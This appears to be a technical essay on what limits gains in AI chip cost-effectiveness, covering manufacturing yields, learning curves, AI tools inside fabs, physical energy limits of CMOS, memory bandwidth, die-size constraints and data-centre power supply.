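A die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of each B200 die, has a 60% yield at 0.064 defects per square centimetre. If a new process starts at 0.2, only 20% of the dies work and each good one costs three times as much. Engineers then raise the yield by finding the sources of defects one by one. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because 2-nanometre production was still new and expensive.

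Designers can raise yield somewhat by including spare circuits or dividing a large die into smaller ones. At the same defect rate, a die half the size has a 77% yield. But dividing the chip moves part of the risk to packaging, where one failure can destroy several good dies and all the memory in the package.

### Learning from production

Falling defect rates are part of a more general pattern, in which products become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The usual formula for this learning curve is

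cost = a × output^(−b)

where output is the total number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast manufacturers learn. Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20% per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is 0.32. Tenfold output multiplies cost by 10^(−0.32), or 0.48, so it roughly halves the cost.

The 20% figure fits memory chips. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that learning rates averaged 20% across seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. DRAM is the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is built. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one. Learning in one generation did little to lower costs in the next.

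If AI-automated design led companies to replace their chips more often, each product would have a shorter production run in which to get cheaper. The lost savings would be small for logic dies, because much of the learning concerns the factory process and benefits every chip made on it. They could be larger for packaging, where each new product may have a different size and arrangement of dies. A new generation of HBM would also put memory makers near the start of a new learning curve.

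Learning curves describe production costs, and during a shortage prices can rise even as costs fall. Spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and prices then rose. Memory makers may well have learned to produce each stack more cheaply, but any savings did not reach buyers.

It is less clear whether output itself causes the fall in cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted several formulas to the early years of each series and tested how well each predicted the later years. The learning curve predicted best, but a formula in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year was nearly as accurate.

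The two formulas are hard to tell apart because output has usually grown exponentially. If output grows at a continuous rate g, the learning curve becomes

cost = a × e^(−b × g × t)

which is also a constant yearly fall. The formulas give different forecasts only when the growth of output changes. Suppose the number of accelerators ever made doubles each year, and then annual production stops growing. The next doubling of the total takes two years and the one after that takes four. With a 20% learning rate, costs fall by 36% over those six years. If costs instead fell by 20% every year regardless of output, they would fall by 74%.

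Cause and effect are also hard to separate in learning curves, because lower prices lead people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the government's needs determined output. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to progress that came with time. War production in the 1940s was very different from modern chip manufacturing, but the result suggests that forecasters shouldn't attribute all of the fall in costs along a learning curve to increased production.

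Learning from production also affects r, because Davidson's central value of 5.2 is based on attributing all of the 28% yearly growth in FLOP per dollar to research. If cumulative GPU output grew at a continuous 30% a year and the 20% learning rate applied to the whole cost, production experience would account for about 10 of the 28 percentage points, and r would fall to 3.4. If the effect of experience were only half as large, as in the wartime data, r would be 4.3. Both values are still well above 1, but AI researchers couldn't speed up the part of the growth that comes from making chips.

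### Could simulation replace production?

AI could weaken this limit if manufacturers learned from simulated wafers, as chip designers already learn from simulated circuits. But a factory is harder to simulate than a circuit, because its yield depends on plasma chemistry, contamination and small differences between machines of the same type. Engineers often don't know the cause of a defect until they find it on a wafer.

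*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023), a study by the equipment maker Lam Research, tested how much AI can reduce the number of trials. Engineers and algorithms competed in a simulation of a step that etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer. They searched for machine settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows, that met a target. Each trial had a price based on real wafers and measurements. The best engineer reached the target for about $105,000. Algorithms that started without human help beat that in fewer than 5% of attempts. In the cheapest approach, the expert made the early, rough choices and an algorithm then took over, which cut the total cost by about half.

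The learning curve gives a way to value such a result. If AI lets a factory learn k times as much from each wafer, the formula becomes

cost = a × (k × output)^(−b)

With k = 2, cost is 20% lower at every level of output, a one-time gain equivalent to one extra doubling of production. For costs to keep falling faster, k would have to keep rising, or AI would have to raise b. Halving the trials needed for one process step also doesn't halve the learning needed for a whole factory, which runs thousands of steps that affect each other.

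The Lam experiment is evidence that AI can choose better trials, but it doesn't show that trials are unnecessary. It used a simulation instead of a real machine, so any setting that worked in the simulation counted as a success. In a fab, engineers would have to check the setting on wafers, and they would need earlier wafers to build an accurate simulation. Current AI systems are much stronger than the algorithms of 2023 and might take over the expert's part. The most plausible near-term effect is a shorter yield ramp with fewer test wafers. Processing each remaining test would still take weeks for a single step repeated several times and months for a complete chip.

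### AI inside the fab

Tools of this kind are separate from automated chip design. They change how a factory makes any chip, so they benefit every customer on the process, including companies that design their chips by hand. Both are part of hardware research in Davidson's model, so a forecaster who wants the effect of design automation alone has to exclude the factory tools.

Computational lithography has the clearest published numbers. The features on a chip are so small that light blurs them, so software distorts the pattern on each mask to make the printed shape come out right. Nvidia announced in 2023 that its cuLitho software ran this calculation 40 times faster on GPUs, which reduced the time for one mask from two weeks to about eight hours. TSMC began using the software in production in 2024, and Nvidia reported speed-ups of 45 to 60 times for the main steps. Most of the speed-up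 came from moving existing calculations to GPUs, and Nvidia credits generative AI with a further factor of two.

A 40-fold speed-up of one step saves at most about two weeks between tape-out and first silicon. Getting a chip two weeks earlier raises FLOP per dollar on a given date by about 1.5%. The faster calculation could be worth more if it lets engineers use curved mask shapes that were previously too slow to compute, since these can print more accurately and raise yield. Nvidia's announcements don't include a figure for this benefit.

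Fabs also use machine learning to sort images of defects, predict machine failures and trace bad wafers back to the step that spoiled them. Companies guard the resulting yields closely and rarely publish them. The World Economic Forum reported in 2020 that Micron's Singapore fab was ramping up new products twice as fast after introducing AI and large-scale data analysis. The figure is for a showcase factory and doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the other changes, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps.

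The possible gains are easier to estimate than the actual ones. Halving the defect rate on the B200's dies would raise their yield from 60% to 77% and save about $200 per chip. Better packaging yields could save more. Epoch AI's cost figures imply that about 79% of B200 packages worked, because the dies and memory cost $3,800 per package but about $4,800 per working chip. Raising that share to 95% would save $800 per chip, or an eighth of the production cost. In a memory shortage, it would also produce 20% more chips from the same HBM, a gain equal to five to six months of progress in FLOP per dollar.

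Nvidia and TSMC have probably realized part of that gain already, since Blackwell's packaging yields improved through 2025. An early part of the improvement came from chip design. Epoch AI notes that a change to the masks fixed the worst yield problem by late 2024. An AI design tool that predicted such problems before tape-out could therefore be worth far more than one that shortened wires, but it would need factory defect data that TSMC has little reason to share widely.

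## Physical limits on better chip design

Tools that predict packaging failures or shrink circuits work within physical limits. Designers decide how many transistors switch for each operation and how far the data travels. Process technology determines how much energy a transistor uses to switch, how small a memory cell can be and how large a die the factory can print. Design improvements would therefore reach their limit much sooner if process technology stopped advancing.

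### The energy of one operation

OpenAI's Jalapeño has a peak speed of 13.4 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second at 700 watts. A watt is a joule per second, so

energy per operation = 700 / (13.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

A logic gate that turns two bits into one erases information, because its output doesn't determine its inputs. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Jalapeño uses 18 million times this minimum per operation.

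Most of that gap is out of reach for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far CMOS can go with this formula:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy of N transistor switches at Q joules each. The second is the energy needed to charge N wires, where L is the average wire length, C is the capacitance per metre and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and sampled from it at random. The table uses the middle of each range to split the gap into four factors.

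| Step | Factor | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's minimum | – | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching reliably despite random heat | 60 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| About 300 switches per operation | 300 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Charging the wires | 4 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Remaining distance to Jalapeño | 245 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Only the last factor is room for improvement within CMOS. The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in each direction. This estimate may be low, because the range the paper prints for wires matches V in the formula instead of V². If the simulation contained the same error, correcting it would roughly double the estimate, which would still be well within the uncertainty.

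Recent chips are all a similar distance from this limit.

| Chip | Number format | Peak operations per joule | Distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207× |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 440× |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240–310× |
| Jalapeño | 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 245× |

The newer chips probably seem to have made no progress since the H100 because of the conversion between formats. Ho and colleagues assume that energy falls with the square of a number's width, so their 16-bit limit is a sixteenth of the 4-bit one. But the energy of moving data falls only in proportion to the width. If the whole chip's energy use fell in proportion to width, Jalapeño would be 3.4 times as efficient as the H100.

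### If process technology stands still

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much design alone could improve efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that current wires have a capacitance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre and a length of about 240 nanometres per transistor, and that the voltage is about 0.7 volts. With these values and 300 switches per operation, the wires would use 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, about a seventh of what Jalapeño uses. If the transistors used the same amount, better design could still reduce energy use by a factor of about four.

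This depends heavily on the number of switches per operation. With 30, the wires alone would allow a 74-fold gain, but with 3,000, Jalapeño would already have passed the limit. As a partial check, Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Some of the extra transistors are needed for work such as control and storage, so they can't all be removed. A four- to tenfold gain in the logic's energy efficiency therefore seems a reasonable guess, which makes the tenfold limit in the earlier growth example look somewhat generous.

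The remaining factor of about 30 would have to come from shorter wires, lower voltages and better insulation between wires, which depend mainly on manufacturing. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that by 2037 transistor spacing will fall from 48 to 38 nanometres and voltage will fall to 0.6 volts, with no change in capacitance. Together these changes would cut wire energy by a factor of only 1.7.

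TSMC's recent progress looks better than that. Its 2-nanometre process uses 30% less power than its 3-nanometre one at the same speed, according to a company abstract posted on SemiWiki. At that rate, ten more generations would provide the factor of 30. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 245-fold gain would take 21 years.

### A forecast of when GPUs stop improving

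In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu extrapolated from 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 instead of starting with physics. They found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the progress. In their model, transistors shrink until they reach a limit of roughly 0.7 to 3 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. Designers then fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until they can no longer do so in about 2033. The model projects that GPU performance will level off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

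In the model, better design can add little once miniaturisation ends. The fewest transistors per core is about 2.4 million among GPUs used for machine learning and 600,000 among all GPUs, so designers could gain at most a factor of four by matching the lower figure. But the forecast excludes 3D stacking and matrix circuits, which were one of the largest sources of past gains, so it applies to the older, general-purpose part of a GPU.

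That makes it hard to compare with a modern accelerator. If a 32-bit operation counts as 64 four-bit operations, as the square rule implies, Jalapeño does the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations at 32 bits, which is within the forecast range. If it counts as eight, Jalapeño is already above the range.

The page also converts its limit into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but that is the whole three-year output of one such GPU, so it would be correct only if the GPU cost a dollar. At $10,000 per GPU, the range would be about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

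### Two orders of magnitude or six

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the estimates that Davidson and colleagues use for the chip technology loop. It estimates that there is room for about two orders of magnitude of improvement within the current paradigm, which is Ho and colleagues' 200-fold figure.

The larger estimate, about six orders of magnitude, starts from Landauer's limit of 3 × 10²⁰ erased bits per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it must erase about eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to cover intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so the gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude.

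Ten erasures is a very low count for an ordinary circuit. Even the simple 4-bit multiplier in Ho and colleagues' paper has 28 gates and adders, most of which lose information. Reliable switching also takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Using the paper's most optimistic values for erasure count and switching energy, and assuming wires use no energy, CMOS would be less than five orders of magnitude better than Jalapeño. Getting close to six orders of magnitude would require a different kind of device.

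Reversible computing could in principle go further, because it avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy stored in the circuit. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their limit, along with analog circuits and computing inside memory. All three might get past the 245-fold limit, but not by arranging today's transistors better. Forethought's figure of six orders of magnitude also covers far more than chip design, and it is for operations per joule, not per dollar.

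### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

The figure for Jalapeño assumes that the numbers are already beside the arithmetic units. Moving them there often takes more energy than the calculation. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists energy figures for 7-nanometre chips, converted here for 16-bit numbers. A picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules.

| Action | Energy (picojoules) |
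|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 0.32 |
| Reading a number from a small on-chip memory | 1.9 |
| Reading a number from HBM2 | 88 |
| Reading a number from ordinary DRAM | 325 |

A chip has to use each number from HBM2 about 270 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch. Newer memory uses less energy per bit. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) roughly estimate that an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 gigabytes per second uses 40 watts, or about 3 picojoules per bit. At that rate, Jalapeño's full bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second would take about 375 watts, more than half its rated power. A design tool that cut all the other energy to zero would therefore less than double the chip's efficiency.

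The energy needed to move data depends largely on how far it travels. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu et al., 2025) puts the energy needed to send one bit at 0.005 picojoules within a die, 0.6 between dies bonded face to face, 2 to reach HBM and 10 to cross a circuit board. Designers can therefore save energy by keeping data near the circuits that use it, or by stacking memory on top of those circuits. Ma and Patterson estimate that moving some computation into the base die of an HBM stack would cut the power used to move data by a factor of two to three.

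Cerebras takes the idea furthest by making one chip from a whole wafer. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found in tests that H100s used up to 74,000 times as much energy to send a byte over their links as the Cerebras CS-3 used to move one between two points on its wafer. This advantage holds only while the model fits on one wafer.

Moving data also takes time. At the H100's clock speed, light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres per cycle. Splitting a training run across thousands of chips makes these delays matter more, because each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that data movement would take longer than arithmetic in three-month runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Designers can add faster links or connect the chips so that messages pass through fewer of them, but neither change improves the arithmetic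 circuits themselves.

### Memory that has stopped shrinking

The cells of on-chip memory, called SRAM, have almost stopped shrinking, which limits how much data can be kept on the chip. SRAM stores each bit in a pair of circuits that must match closely, and tiny manufacturing differences matter more as transistors shrink. Between TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre processes, density rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, while the SRAM cell shrank by 5% in one version and not at all in another, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. Lapedus reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the 2-nanometre process fits about 10% more memory into the same area.

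If a die is half logic and half SRAM, making only the logic 1.65 times denser shrinks the die by 20%, compared with 39% if the SRAM shrank equally. SRAM then takes up 62% of the die. Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* points out that chips already at the maximum size have no room for more SRAM, so they rely more on slower external memory.

Even if the largest printable die contained nothing but SRAM, it could store only about 4 gigabytes at the 2-nanometre density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights needs 500 gigabytes, or more than 120 such dies.

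External memory can hold the weights but can't deliver them fast enough. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Jalapeño, which has unusually high bandwidth, can still do 870 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. That byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token. The chip therefore has to work on about 220 users' tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Adding more arithmetic units would not speed up a system that serves fewer users at once.

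Designers can choose a different kind of memory. *RPU* (2026) models a much smaller version of HBM that uses 1.45 picojoules per bit instead of 3.44 and provides five times the bandwidth per dollar. Each gigabyte costs 1.81 times as much, and one module holds only 768 megabytes, so a trillion-weight model would need about 650 modules. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of flash memory could match HBM4's bandwidth with about ten times the capacity, but each read takes microseconds to begin and frequent writing wears the memory out. Flash would suit a model's weights, which don't change while the model is in use. An accelerator designer would need a memory maker to produce either part.

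### Heat and the size of a die

Stacking memory and logic shortens the wires but makes the chip harder to cool, because more heat has to leave through the same surface. Ma and Patterson suggest running stacked logic at a lower clock speed and voltage, which reduces performance only slightly when memory is the bottleneck.

Voltage is one of the strongest controls designers have, since the energy of each operation depends on its square. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would roughly halve that energy. If the clock also had to slow by 30%, the chip would need 43% more logic to do the same work. On a chip with the B200's cost structure, that would add about 6% to production cost, before any extra packaging. The manufacturing process determines how low the voltage can go. Leakage becomes a problem at around 0.2 volts, and Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.5 volts for the practical minimum.

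The extra logic takes up die area, and the largest AI dies are already near 26 by 33 millimetres, the most that current lithography machines can expose at once. *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) explains that ASML's next-generation High NA machines print finer features but expose only 26 by 16.5 millimetres at a time. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* reports that TSMC intends to use the High NA machines in volume from 2030. A large die would then need two exposures that line up exactly, which slows production and creates a seam where defects are likely.

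ASML (2026) and TSMC want to restore the full area with masks twice as wide, but they don't expect the system to be production-ready until 2033. Until then, designers can divide a processor into smaller dies, which have better yields, as the earlier defect calculation showed. However, by Dayo and colleagues' figures, sending a bit between dies takes at least 120 times as much energy as sending it within one. AI layout tools could help by finding divisions that send less data between dies.

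### What specialisation has left to give

Much of the past growth in speed came from shorter number formats, which cannot get much shorter. Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent only 16 values between −6 and 6. It works because each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per number. Even a 1-bit format would be only four times shorter, and models would probably lose accuracy long before that point. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls it implausible that such gains could continue.

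Each further cut in numerical precision also saves less. Earlier cuts saved so much because they shrank the multipliers, but Lemieux and Overton note that additions now use more resources than multiplications. Adders need extra width to keep the running total accurate.

Using weights narrower than 4 bits can still save some energy. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot-control accelerator that uses 2-bit weights in the first step of a calculation and 4-bit weights in the last. The design needs 31% of the energy it would with 8-bit weights. Its weights average 3 bits, so the saving over a plain 4-bit design would probably be closer to a quarter. Reading external memory still takes 51% of the energy.

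Sparsity reduces arithmetic but often not memory use. Many current language models contain "experts", separate groups of weights of which only a few process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 per layer. The chip skips the calculations for the unused experts, but the system still has to store them because the next token may use them. Ma and Patterson find that this design makes memory and communication harder during inference. The savings are therefore in arithmetic, which was already the less demanding part of the work.

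Processing in memory avoids much of the data movement by putting small processors on the memory die. This could give five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But memory manufacturing processes produce slow, power-hungry logic, and software has to break the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. For data centres, Ma and Patterson of Google prefer to put processors and memory on separate dies placed close together. This offers two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces up to a thousand times larger.

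The most extreme specialisation is to build one model's weights into the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that this would cut the energy of each multiply-and-add from 201 picojoules to 4, a 50-fold gain, or 10- to 15-fold with the host computer included. Nobody has built the chip. The comparison also assumes that a GPU fetches a weight every time it uses it, whereas a data-centre GPU fetches a weight once and uses it for many users. With 100 users per fetch, the 50-fold gain falls to about 11-fold.

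### Models that change before the chip ships

*AI+HW 2035*, a research roadmap (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), describes a basic mismatch between AI models, which change within months, and hardware, which takes years. Cerebras and Groq both designed chips that kept everything in SRAM. Language models soon outgrew that memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM. OpenAI knows more about its own future models than any outside chip company does, yet it made Jalapeño a general inference chip.

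A specialised chip has to do enough extra work per dollar to make up for its shorter useful life and the risk that its model becomes obsolete before the chip arrives. Suppose a general accelerator is useful for five years, while a chip fixed to one model does ten times as much work per dollar each year but is useful for only one. Over its life, the fixed chip does twice as much work per dollar. With a 50% chance that the model is obsolete before the chip arrives, the two chips do the same expected work per dollar. If faster design lowered that risk to 20%, the fixed chip would do 1.6 times as much.

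Automated design could use more of the room for improvement that exists within physical limits, but it would not change those limits. A chip fixed to one AI model would be risky even if design were instant, because the model would have to stay in use through five to seven months of manufacturing and then long enough to repay the design cost, which would be spread over fewer chips. Small changes to a proven accelerator, such as a different balance of memory and arithmetic, carry much less of this risk.

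### When energy limits the supply of computation

These energy limits don't directly determine chip prices. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. FLOP per dollar can rise a great deal without any gain in energy efficiency if factories make chips more cheaply or sellers accept lower profits. An efficient chip can also deliver few FLOP per dollar if it is expensive.

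Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost of computation as hardware gets cheaper. If the H100's price fell 100-fold and its power use stayed the same, the five-year cost of the chip and its electricity would fall from $33,000 to $3,300, making computation only ten times cheaper. For the B200, electricity is already a large expense relative to the chip's production cost, though less so relative to its price. At the 1,200 watts Nvidia rates it for in the GB200, five years of electricity cost about $5,300, while the chip costs $6,400 to produce.

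A shortage of power brings the two limits together sooner. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's main constraint is data-centre power, not budget or floor space, because new grid connections take longer to arrive than chips. For a company in that position,

total computation = available power × operations per joule

Doubling the efficiency of a GB300 would save its owner about $3,000 in electricity over five years, or 6% of the cost of buying and running it. If the owner can't get more power, the same improvement would double the computation the site can do, while a cheaper chip with the same efficiency would not increase it. When power is the limit, designers should accept a higher price per chip in return for lower power use, for example by using more silicon at a lower voltage.

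Over the long run, the limit on operations per joule caps how much computation a given power supply can support. A 10-gigawatt site running for a year at Ho and colleagues' limit could do about 9 × 10³¹ 16-bit operations. That is slightly less than the 10³² that Davidson's central case requires for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks with 2020 algorithms. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's entire energy use would allow about 10³⁵ operations. Better algorithms have already lowered the computation such an AI would need, and companies can add power by installing gas turbines at their data centres. They could therefore make up the shortfall with enough time and money, although adding power would not raise the limit on operations per joule.
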